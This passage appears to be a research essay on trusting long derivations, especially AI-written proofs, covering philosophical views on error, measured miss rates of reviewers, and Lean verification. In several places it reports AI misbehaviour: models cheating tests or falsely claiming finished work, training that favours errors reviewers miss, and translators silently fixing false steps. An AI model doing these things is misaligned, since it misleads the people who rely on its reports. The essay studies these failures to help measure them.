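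Burge disagreed. *Content Preservation* begins with Descartes, who knew that long deductions are more prone to error than simple insights but still thought they could give demonstrative knowledge. Burge accepts this view, except for Descartes's claim to certainty, because he thinks memory often works as storage. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that a "purely preservative" process keeps a belief available with the support it already had and adds no more. So "My memory is reliable" is not an extra premise in every long proof. Burge discusses memory in a paper about testimony because he thinks communication can preserve beliefs in a similar way.

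David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith reply that memory reconstructs things as well as storing them, so every inference depends partly on empirical support. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* (2002) defends Burge but says his view needs an account of how memory preserves content.

A long derivation illustrates the objection. Suppose page two shows that every agent *with write access* appears in the log. By page five, the engineer remembers this as "every agent appears in the log", and page five uses it in that form. The argument on page two is correct, and the step on page five follows from what she remembers, but the derivation as a whole has a gap. Burge can say that her memory didn't preserve the belief, so it didn't preserve the support either. But this may feel exactly the same to her as a case in which her memory did preserve the belief.

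### Hume on long demonstrations

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, gives a more general reason for doubt. He says that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain and infallible, but that people are fallible when they apply them. So whenever we reason, he argues, we should also judge how likely we are to have reasoned correctly, by comparing the occasions on which our understanding has deceived us with those on which it was right. He concludes that all knowledge, even in mathematics, turns into probability.

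Hume doesn't think the probability has to be low. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* summarizes Hume's description of a mathematician who becomes more confident in a result as he double-checks it, asks his peers, and sees how people respond when he publishes it. Hume also observes that merchants lay out long accounts in a way that makes mistakes show up, rather than simply trusting the certainty of arithmetic.

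He then gives a more extreme argument. If I need a second judgment about my reasoning, I also need a third about the second, and so on. Each judgment adds a new doubt, so my confidence should eventually shrink to nothing. De Pierris notes in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning* that commentators have concentrated on this argument, although she finds the earlier one much more interesting.

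The earlier one is also more convincing. The engineer has no reason to multiply 90% by itself for each new doubt, which would put her below 50% after seven rounds. Suppose she thinks that she judges derivations correctly 90% of the time, and then admits that the true figure might be 85% or 95%, with equal probability. Her best estimate is still 90%, because being unsure how reliable she is doesn't in itself make her less reliable.

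### Schechter on self-doubt

Joshua Schechter's *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* uses doubts like these to argue against Single-Premise Closure, roughly the principle that if you are justified in believing something and competently deduce a conclusion from it, you are also justified in believing the conclusion.

The principle doesn't work with many premises because you might be justified in believing each of a thousand claims while being fairly sure that one of them is false. This can't happen with a single premise, because if P entails Q, Q is true whenever P is.

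Schechter's objection concerns possible mistakes in the deductions themselves. Suppose someone starts from one justified premise and makes an extremely long series of simple deductions, all of them competent. He knows that people occasionally slip, so he should suspect that he has too. According to Schechter, he therefore shouldn't believe the conclusion, even though he is justified in believing the premise. This applies even if he has an excellent record, unlike Huemer's Irresponsible Mathematician, who knew that his own was bad.

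If every deduction in the series passed on full justification, the last conclusion would be as well justified as the first premise. So Schechter has to say that the justification runs out somewhere, although no step is worse than the others. The natural explanation is that justification comes in degrees and each step loses a little of it. A defender of closure could also say that the principle holds only without defeaters, and that suspecting a slip is a defeater. This would save the principle, but the thinker still shouldn't believe his conclusion.

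### How small risks add up

If each of n steps is right with probability p, and mistakes in different steps are independent, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. For 200 steps at 99.9% each, this is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. For 100 steps at 99% each, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

| Number of steps | Each 99% likely to be right | Each 99.9% | Each 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
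| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

These percentages are for steps that a reader has already checked. For example, if an author gets one step in 200 wrong and the reader misses one mistake in five, about one step in 1,000 is still wrong, so 99.9% are right. The numbers are invented, and real ones for AI systems have to be measured. The percentages also depend on what counts as a step. Dividing a step into ten smaller ones doesn't make the argument less likely to be right, because each smaller step is less likely to be wrong.

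The first assumption to question is that errors are independent. Mistakes often come in groups, since someone who misunderstands a rule may misapply it throughout the argument. If the 200 steps came in 20 groups of ten, and each group was either all right or all wrong, the probability that every step was right would be 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. However the errors are grouped, that probability can't be below 0.80, because the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of 200 chances of one in a thousand, which is 20%.

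The calculation also treats every mistake as fatal, though many can be repaired. Easwaran says that the classification of finite simple groups almost certainly contains some invalid steps, but that there is good reason to think people can fix them. If only one mistake in ten were beyond repair, the 200-step argument would have a 0.98 probability of containing no fatal mistake. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* compares a proof to a toaster under guarantee, but repairing a derivation doesn't undo actions already taken because of it, such as deleting a backup.

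A second reader helps a great deal if she tends to miss different mistakes from the first. If she catches four in five of the mistakes the first reader missed, the remaining mistakes fall to one in 5,000 steps, and the chance that the derivation has none rises from 0.82 to 0.96. But if both readers forget about empty lists, the second doesn't help on page four. Two separate derivations of the same conclusion also help. If each has a 0.82 chance of having no mistakes, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one has none is about 0.97. But if the same system wrote both from the same outdated list of permissions, both could easily be wrong.

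Finally, a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is wrong. Suppose the engineer has other evidence that would make the conclusion about the backups 90% likely even if the derivation contained a mistake. If the premises are true, the probability of the conclusion is then 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.9, or about 98%. A surprising conclusion is less likely to be true if its derivation is wrong, so its probability would rise much less. The estimate also shouldn't rise because everyone in the office wants the backups to be safe.

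Some arguments are too long for a person to check. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, give the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof takes a few hundred pages of ordinary mathematics, but the formal version checked by a computer has hundreds of millions of elementary steps. They estimate that a person reading a thousand steps an hour would need centuries to read a proof of that kind. The reader therefore has to rely on a machine, and the question is what reason she has to trust it.

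### A reader who has followed every step

Suppose the derivation has 200 steps, and the engineer has followed all of them but can't hold the whole argument in her mind. On Burge's view, she may still rely on the earlier results as long as her memory has preserved them and she has no particular reason to think it has failed.

Huemer's view is harder to apply, since it requires an impression that the conclusion is true in light of the premises, and nobody has a single impression that covers 200 steps. But she had such an impression at each step, so she could become justified in believing the intermediate results one at a time. Her knowledge that small risks of error add up is then a partial defeater, so she may believe the conclusion, but less firmly than she believed any single step.

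Under the proof requirement, a reader can be justified in accepting a 200-step argument as well as a two-step one, but only if every step follows. She should be less sure, though, whether every step follows in the longer argument. On De Toffoli's view, her justification would again depend on the standards of other competent readers, who may never have applied them to so long an argument.

At 0.82, Schechter could let her believe the conclusion with some caution. With 1,000 steps, the figure would be 0.37, and he would advise her to withhold belief even though she found no errors, unless she had other support for the conclusion. Hume would tell her to lower her confidence because the argument is long, and to raise it again once someone else has checked the argument.

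Hume's advice is the easiest for the engineer to follow, because it specifies what would change her confidence and by roughly how much. But it requires a record of past mistakes. She has some idea of how often she makes mistakes in her own calculations, but she can't learn how often the AI system makes them by rereading the same six pages.

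## Whether an AI argument that looks valid is likely to be valid

The engineer needs to know how often this AI system's derivations are flawed, and what share of the flawed ones the people or programs reviewing them pass as sound (the miss rate). She can't get either number from the derivation itself, and she is unlikely to find either for derivations about backup permissions. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where experts have checked several collections of AI proofs, and from experiments in which researchers planted errors in scientific papers and counted how many a reviewer caught.

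### What experts found in AI proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published, so the systems can't look up the answers. For the first round, in February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) set ten problems and posted encrypted answers. OpenAI tried all ten with an unreleased model. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company's chief scientist wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of the proofs, including the one for problem 2, had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which came out six days after the proofs, gives the number as five. The company had thought the proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

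So at least one proof in six had seemed right to its early readers and then turned out to be wrong. The Sociable also reports that the First Proof team tried publicly available models, which produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two of those proofs were correct.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, a more formal test of four AI systems on ten new problems in late May and early June. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two experts read each one. They could rate a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and wouldn't need to see the correction.

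A technical fault kept one system from producing a solution to one problem, which left 39 solutions. The editors rated 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. By this standard, 17 of the 39, or 44%, were good enough.

At least five of the rejected solutions included an admission that they were incomplete, which gave readers a reason to doubt them. Others contained no such warning. One solution to problem 5 was presented as a complete and unconditional proof. Its decisive step cited a known result to show that a property holds everywhere, but the result shows only that it holds *almost* everywhere, which allows exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. The error resembles the one on page four of the engineer's derivation, where the step also holds except in a case that the text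 never rules out.

A solution to problem 4 failed in a different way. It quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and easily deduced the result from it. But the paper contains no such theorem, and the quoted statement was essentially what the system had to prove. The deduction is valid, so a reviewer who only checks whether each step follows from the one before would pass it. The premise is presumably true as well, since the mathematician had a proof of the result. But Huemer's conditions for inferential justification also require a reason to accept the premise that isn't already a reason to accept the conclusion, and the reader has none.

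The referees repeatedly saw AI solutions work through routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing papers that don't contain the claimed result. This pattern helps expert reviewers somewhat, because they check the hardest steps most closely, but the engineer may not know which steps those are. The pattern is also based only on errors the referees found, and any they missed may be in other parts of the solutions.

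The third round took place in October 2026, with five systems, ten new problems and again about thirty referees. The scores below come from the project's own announcement (First Proof, 2026) and from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models.

| System | Main models used | Problems solved, out of 10 |
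|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Ten problems are too few to rank systems that scored close together, but the scores varied widely. Three of the systems used GPT-6 Astra, and they solved nine, seven and four problems. So how often an AI's arguments are right depends on the model and on how people have set it up to search for proofs and check them.

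This time the organizers gave negative scores for wrong solutions and zero for blank ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring counts the burden of reading an incorrect proof as part of the result. Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. For someone who already has a proof from Siege, the relevant success rate is therefore three in five rather than three in ten. Many announced results have had no comparable scrutiny. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in August that none of ten results from OpenAI had been peer reviewed.

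### Presuming that a proof is valid

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked AI models to prove the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. These are much more familiar than research problems, which are hard by design. For each proposition, a model could use only Euclid's definitions, his starting assumptions and the earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted it once each.

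A separate AI judge then examined every proof under instructions close to default acceptance. It checked that the proof covered every case and cited nothing that came later in Euclid. Beyond that, it had to presume the proof was valid unless it found an unsupported claim, a citation that merely restated what needed proving, or a cited result that didn't entail the claim. It had to decide borderline cases in the proof's favor. A further check looked for contradictions in the geometry, such as a point that has to be inside a circle in one step and outside it in another.

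These checks flagged 29 of the 1,395 Opus proofs. Two of the study's authors reviewed all 29 and confirmed 26 of the errors. In the other three, the judge had faulted Opus for leaving out a case that the proposition didn't mention. Opus then tried again with a summary of each error, and all 26 new proofs passed the same checks. The judge found no errors in the proofs by Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, but no expert reviewed them.

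The 26 confirmed errors are an error rate of 1.9%, far lower than in the First Proof rounds, but this counts only errors that the checks flagged. The geometry check found 11 of them in proofs that the judge had already accepted, so the judge caught only 15 of the 26, a miss rate of 42%. In proofs like these, each step seems sound and only the combination is impossible. The true miss rate is higher if there are also errors that neither check found.

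Quite a few of the accepted proofs could contain errors. The experts looked at 18 of the 371 accepted proofs that took a different route from the standard human proof, and found no errors. But if 15% of the 371 were wrong, a random sample of 18 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. And the experts didn't sample the 934 accepted proofs that stayed closer to the standard route. I doubt the real error rate is anywhere near 15%, because this is some of the best-known mathematics in the world. But the study can't show that it is below 2%.

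### What AI reviewers miss

Researchers who plant errors in a paper know how many there are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. Several AI models and two commercial review tools then reviewed the papers between March and June 2026. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

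The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether they had left any out, but no system did. The gap on page four of the engineer's derivation is also an omission, because nobody has stated or checked that every agent has a supervisor. A reviewer who looks only for false sentences may miss an omission.

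Pooling the reviews helped a great deal, but less than it could have, because the systems tended to miss the same errors. On Litvak's leaderboard, 7 in 100 errors were missed by all eleven systems, compared with about one in 6,500 if the systems had missed errors independently. Running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, also found that AI reviewers resemble one another. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that people and AI models had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Reviews by GPT-5.2 did better than each paper's top-rated human reviewer on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence. But the issues raised by pairs of AI reviewers overlapped far more than those raised by pairs of human reviewers (21% against 3%). The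 AI reviewers also raised some issues that no human had, so a person and an AI model may review a paper better together than two AI models would.

A reviewer whose complaints are usually right can still miss many errors. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a checker based on GPT-5 was right and how many errors it caught. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and the researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They then planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught only 60% of these (two thirds of the mathematical ones). So a line this checker flags is probably wrong, but there could easily still be an error if it flags nothing. Litvak didn't measure how many of the 512 comments GPT-5.5 made while catching 71 errors were false alarms.

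These rates are for single errors, but the engineer needs a rate for whole arguments. Catching one error is enough to stop a derivation, so if a derivation contains three errors and a checker independently misses each with probability 40%, it passes only about 6% of the time. A derivation with one error still passes 40% of the time. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, as Litvak acknowledges.

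Human review of human work is evidently not a high standard, because reviewers let many mistakes through. Bianchi and colleagues also ran their checker on 2,500 papers that reviewers at three leading AI venues had already accepted. It flagged at least one mistake in 99% of them, and an average of 4.7 per paper, though most of the mistakes were minor and some of the flags were surely wrong.

### When a gap counts as an error

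A miss rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies. Under the policy for olympiad solutions, leaving out a nontrivial part of the argument is a substantial error, even if the strategy is right. Under the policy for research-level solutions, the same gap is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it that nobody has shown to fail. Passing such a proof therefore counts as a miss only under the olympiad policy.

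A mathematician might call the gap on page four minor because one added premise would repair it, but it is serious for the engineer until someone has checked that the premise is true. She therefore needs a miss rate measured with a definition of "flawed" that fits her decision.

Experts also disagree about particular proofs. In evaluating solutions to the first round of First Proof problems, *RMA* (2026) called a solution correct only if every assigned expert thought so, and inconclusive if they were divided. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referee reports from the second round to build a test for automated proof checkers. It kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 24 errors across 16 proofs. This filter makes the answer key more reliable but probably removes some of the subtlest errors, so checkers may miss a smaller share of errors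 on the test than they would in practice.

### How much a passed review tells the engineer

Bayes' rule combines the two numbers, as in the earlier example of referees and 100 submissions. Those referees accepted every sound argument, but real reviewers reject some. Suppose 80% of a system's arguments are valid, and reviewers pass 95% of the valid ones and 20% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 arguments, they pass 76 valid and 4 flawed ones, so an argument that passes is valid with probability 76/80, or 0.95. If the reviewers instead pass 60% of the flawed arguments, they pass 12 of them, and the probability falls to 76/88, or about 0.86.

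In general,

P(valid | passed) = P(valid) × P(passed | valid) ÷ [P(valid) × P(passed | valid) + P(flawed) × P(passed | flawed)].

The table gives the result for other numbers, still assuming that reviewers pass 95% of valid arguments.

| Share of arguments that are valid | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 20% | Miss rate 40% | Miss rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
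| 70% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The shares of 90%, 70% and 40% come from ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean in the October round, and the miss rate of 40% is roughly what Bianchi and colleagues found for planted errors. These figures come from different kinds of work, so combining them is only an illustration. But it shows that after the same careful reading, an argument can be almost certainly valid or only slightly more likely to be valid than not, depending on what produced it.

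The rule is easier to apply using odds. A passed review multiplies the odds that the argument is valid by 95% divided by the miss rate. Odds of 4 to 1 become 19 to 1 if the miss rate is 20%, but about 6 to 1 if it is 60%. To raise the probability that the argument is valid from 80% to 99%, the reviewers could miss no more than about 4% of flawed arguments, which is far better than any single system did in Litvak's experiment.

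If the engineer doesn't know the miss rate but thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, she can use the average, 40%, which puts the probability that the derivation is valid at about 0.90. That works for one derivation. If her company accepts fifty, the uncertainty doesn't average out, because all fifty have gone through the same review. About seven of them are probably flawed if the review's miss rate is 60%, compared with two or three if it is 20%.

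The share of valid arguments also depends on what people ask for. Every proposition of Euclid's that Li and colleagues used has a correct proof. But someone asked the AI system to show that the backups are safe, and if they aren't, no sound derivation exists. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from AI companies on coding tasks that are similarly impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. So a good record on provable statements may be little guide to what the engineer would have received if the backups were unsafe.

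### The errors that training leaves behind

Bowkis and colleagues also give a reason to expect that people will miss more errors in AI work than in human work. Their subject is AI agents that do research on AI safety, but the argument is more general:

1. Developers train models partly on whether people approve of their output.
2. People disapprove of errors they notice, so training makes those errors rarer.
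3. People approve of output whose errors they don't notice, so training doesn't make those errors rarer.
4. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among the ones that people are least likely to catch.

This claim rests on an argument rather than a measurement. The evidence cited to show that the problem already exists is Feldman and Karbasi's *Gödel Test* (September 2025), which reports compelling but false proofs.

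Even if this argument is right, an approved argument is not necessarily less likely to be valid. Suppose that reviewers pass 95% of valid arguments, 5% of those with an obvious error, and 60% of those with a hidden error. Training could then either raise or lower the share of approved arguments that are valid.

| 100 arguments | Valid | Obvious error | Hidden error | Miss rate | Probability that a passed argument is valid |
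|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 10 | 10 | 33% | 0.92 |
| Training replaces obvious errors with correct steps | 89 | 1 | 10 | 55% | 0.93 |
| Training replaces obvious errors with hidden ones | 80 | 1 | 19 | 57% | 0.87 |

The miss rate rises sharply in both cases, because few obvious errors are left to catch. But reviewers who pass an argument are worse off only if training has turned obvious errors into hidden ones. Bowkis and colleagues also have this possibility in mind when they say that optimization could make errors increasingly hard to spot, but they don't show which effect is larger.

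They also call proving a mathematical result a "crisp" task, meaning one with clear standards of success. They worry mainly about tasks that lack such standards and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The first step of the argument doesn't apply if developers reward a model for proofs that a reliable program has verified, rather than for proofs that people like.

But something similar can happen without training, if a system produces many attempts and shows people only the one that looks best. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports on an AI system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system searched for proofs and submitted ones that its own AI verifiers had accepted. The official graders gave four of its six proofs full marks and the other two only one point out of seven. A jury of AI models that had no part in choosing the proofs had also given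 credit to those two.

Six proofs is a very small sample, and these verifiers were AI models, not people. Still, this is what we'd expect from a search that continues until a proof passes. When the system can't find a correct proof, it can still find a wrong one that its verifiers accept. OpenAI's staff did a milder version of this by hand in February, when they presented the best of a few attempts for some problems.

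### Errors that people don't expect

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could then see what the test was for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name.

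There is good evidence that AI models write proofs differently from humans. In the Euclid study by Li and colleagues, about 40% of the citations in Opus's proofs were to definitions and starting assumptions, compared with 13% in the standard human proofs. Opus's proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words against 314. The extra length gives a reader more to check, but it doesn't show that the errors are harder to find.

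The First Proof reports suggest that strange errors can be easy to catch. One AI system invented a theorem and attributed it to the person who set the problem, which a mathematician would be very unlikely to do, and all three referees noticed. Another solution rested on a made-up definition and cited a paper from before anyone had defined the concept in that setting, and the referee spotted this too. By contrast, Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to find an error that any student might make, which was confusing "everywhere" with "almost everywhere".

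So whether a mistake is humanlike matters less than whether the reviewer makes the check that would expose it. A reviewer who looks up each cited theorem will catch an invented one, whether a person or an AI invented it. The referees knew the literature well enough to be suspicious, but an engineer who assumes that citations are genuine because her colleagues' citations always have been would not have that protection.

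### Defeater or weaker support

A high miss rate weakens the engineer's justification but does not defeat it entirely. Even with a miss rate of 60%, finding no error raises the probability that the argument is valid from 80% to 86%. Her reading is still evidence, though weaker, so the miss rate is a partial undermining defeater.

If valid arguments passed a reviewer's check 95% of the time and flawed ones passed just as often, she would learn nothing from finding no error. If flawed arguments passed even more often, finding no error would count slightly against the argument. This could happen if she judged mostly by how smoothly a text reads. In the second First Proof round, the referees rejected one solution that they found generally lucid, because its most important step was missing. They accepted another as essentially flawless, although one of them found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

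Huemer can accept all this. The engineer has less justification if she knows that the miss rate is high, and she keeps what she had if she knows nothing about it. But almost everyone who works with AI systems now knows something about it. Even without exact figures, she has some reason to trust her impression less if she has heard that AI systems often write convincing but wrong proofs.

On a literal reading of De Toffoli's view, a rate of 86% would be enough, because most accepted arguments would be sound, even though about one in seven would be flawed. Under the proof requirement, these figures affect only how sure the engineer should be that she has a proof.

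A system's poor record can weaken the case for accepting its argument more than a reviewer's miss rate does. All of Humanize's submissions in October contained major errors. A reviewer who knew this and found no error in its next proof of a research-level result should conclude that she had probably missed one. The same record would be much weaker evidence about a short derivation from a company's permission rules, which is a far easier task. So I think the general evidence about AI arguments weakens the default of accepting those that seem valid but doesn't remove it, and that only a bad record on similar work, or a review that doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones, would remove it completely.

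### Measuring the miss rate

The engineer's company could measure how many valid and how many flawed derivations its reviewers pass. It would collect derivations by the same AI system, about the same kind of question and of similar length, and use a method much stronger than ordinary review to find out which are flawed. Reviewers who don't know the answers would then judge them under normal conditions, including the usual time pressure. The correct answer to some of the questions should be one that nobody wants, so that the system has the chance to argue for something false.

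To estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within ten percentage points, the company needs roughly 60 flawed derivations. If one derivation in five is flawed, it has to collect about 300 derivations to find that many. If the error rate is as low as in the Euclid study, it has to collect more than 3,000. Finding out which are flawed also takes a lot of work, since First Proof needed thirty experts to referee 39 solutions.

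Planting errors takes less work, and the company could include omissions, such as a missing premise about supervisors. But it would then learn only how well its reviewers find errors that somebody thought to plant. A sensible compromise would be to plant most of the errors and also study a smaller number of natural ones, to see whether reviewers miss those more often.

To test the selection argument, the same reviewers could judge arguments from a model before and after training on human approval, without knowing which were which. If the number of flawed arguments they passed went up, and not just the miss rate, training would have made errors harder to see. To find out whether AI errors are especially hard for people to catch, researchers could mix flawed arguments by people and by AI systems, matched for length and subject, and compare the miss rates. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using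 tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, so that experts can supply the right answers while non-experts do the reviewing. The mistaken proof for problem 5 would be a good first test case, because all three experts rejected it and a non-expert could easily miss its error.

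## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

If a program could check every step of the engineer's derivation, the errors human readers miss would matter much less. Programs called proof assistants do this for arguments written in a formal language. OpenAI used one, Lean, for many of the mathematical results it published in 2026.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose somebody translates the heart of the backup derivation into Lean. Leaving out the lines that declare what agents, people and deletions are, it might look like this:

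```
def Approved (d : Deletion) :=
  ∀ p, Supervises p (agent d) → Approves p d

theorem backups_safe
    (rule : ∀ d p, Executed d → Supervises p (agent d) → Approves p d) :
    ∀ d, Executed d → Approved d :=
  fun d h p s => rule d p h s
```

"∀" means "for every" and the arrow means "if … then". The text begins with a definition of "Approved". The theorem's one premise, named "rule", is that if a deletion goes through and a person supervises the agent that requested it, that person has approved it. The conclusion is that every deletion that goes through is approved, and the last line is the proof.

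Lean is based on a system called dependent type theory (Chen and Jiang, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). Most programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type, called a proof term. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof term above takes a deletion d, a proof h that it went through, a person p, and a proof s that p supervises the agent. It passes all four to the rule, which returns a proof that p approved d, as the definition of "Approved" requires.

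A small program called the kernel then checks that the proof term has the type given by the statement. People usually generate long proof terms with other programs, including AI systems, and they don't have to trust those programs because the kernel checks the result. Chen and Jiang credit this method with "absolute reliability", which is slightly too strong, because people have found bugs in proof checkers. But the kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and anyone who doubts it can run the same proof through a checker that somebody else wrote.

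A proof can also rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has a few standard ones, and users can add their own. If someone adds a false axiom, Lean may accept a proof of something false. Users can also write "sorry" where a proof should be, and Lean will accept the statement with a warning. This is useful for unfinished work, but a theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma is itself unproved. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list shows whether the theorem or any lemma it relies on uses "sorry".

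If the kernel worked correctly, a successful check establishes that the encoded argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion, as the file defines its terms, follows from the stated premises and the listed axioms. The check doesn't establish that the premises are true or that the definitions mean what a reader takes them to mean.

### A correct proof with a bad definition

The proof above is correct, but it doesn't show that the backups are safe. The definition counts a deletion as approved if every supervisor of the agent approved it, so any deletion by an agent with no supervisors counts as approved. This is the same mistake as on page four of the derivation, but it is now in a definition instead of a step, so the kernel has nothing to reject. A reader who looks only at the conclusion, "every deletion that goes through is approved", can't tell that the definition is flawed.

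A better definition would require that at least one person approved the deletion ("∃" means "there is"):

```
def Approved (d : Deletion) := ∃ p, Approves p d
```

Now the old proof fails, and no other proof can replace it, because the rule doesn't restrict agents without supervisors. Whoever is writing the proof soon finds that it needs another premise, that every agent has a supervisor, and with that premise the proof is easy. Formalizing the derivation would have exposed the gap the engineer missed, provided that somebody had defined approval properly. She would still have to check the company's file to see whether the new premise is true.

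*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition encoded in Lean, the theorem stated in the manuscript, and the achievement claimed in the publicity. In the backup example, the encoded proposition is about supervisors, while the published theorem is that no automated agent can delete a backup without a person's approval. The advertised achievement might be that the backups are safe, which would also cover broken disks and careless employees. The kernel checks only the encoded proposition. Somebody has to compare its meaning with the published theorem, and then judge whether the theorem supports the publicity.

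### Translations that repair the argument

People increasingly use AI models to translate ordinary arguments into Lean, a task called autoformalization. If a derivation contains a false step and the model replaces it with a true one without saying so, Lean will accept a proof of the true step, and the reader will conclude that the original was right.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FaithformBench*, using 12,784 steps from 1,179 mathematical solutions that experts had marked as free of errors. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. An AI model made a false version of each step by changing a small detail, such as a sign or number. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, and another model tried to prove each translation or its negation. If that model proved the translation of a false step, the translator had probably corrected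 the step.

All four specialized translators often corrected false steps. Goedel, which best preserved correct steps, also corrected the most errors, perhaps because developers train such models to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) corrected errors much less often. They are far larger and were instructed to translate mistakes exactly as written, so the comparison doesn't show that specialized training alone caused the difference.

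Some of the "corrections" are strange. Given the false claim that 2 × 54 = 118, one system produced a theorem with the right answer, 108. GPT-5.2 turned a false claim that a line segment was 12 units long into the theorem that 12 = 12. Claude Opus 4.7 received an equation in which the change from a purchase equals the amount paid plus the cost. It assumed the equation as a premise and then derived it from that premise. Qwen Plus made a false formula about fractions true by declaring the variable to be a whole number. Lean rounds whole-number division down, so both sides came to zero.

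Nearly all the steps meant to be false were false. Three AI judges rated 97.8% of the changes effective on average, and people who labelled a sample of 219 agreed with one of the judges 95.9% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test of the specialized systems with simple automatic edits, the share of altered steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by roughly 9 to 11 percentage points on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think more obvious errors are easier to correct silently. However, the simple edits also sometimes left a step true, which may explain part of the rise.

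The benchmark gives only a lower bound on how often translation is unfaithful. It misses any case in which the prover fails, and any in which a true step is translated into a different true statement. It also tests single steps, whereas mathematicians who formalize a major theorem normally examine its statement with some care. But its results are a good reason not to ask an AI system to translate its own derivation and then report only that Lean accepted it.

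In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025), one instance of GPT-5 writes a proof and another criticizes it, and they repeat this until the critic accepts the proof or time runs out. GPT-5 then translates the proof into Lean, and a person compares the premises and conclusion of the Lean version with those of the original theorem. If the person and Lean are both right, the formal proof establishes the theorem. Le Duc and Liberti emphasize that this doesn't show the *original* proof was right, since nobody has compared the steps in between. They also warn that people tend to trust a "formally certified" proof beyond all doubt, so a mismatch would be hard to catch. The comparison was slow, and they asked readers not to take any of their proofs as correct until it was finished.

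The comparison has to include the definitions. In the backup example, the conclusion reads the same under both definitions of "Approved". As a good precaution, a person can write the definitions and the statement first, put "sorry" where the proof should go, and let the AI system supply only the proof. A program can then check that the system did not change the statement or add axioms.

### The audit of ten results

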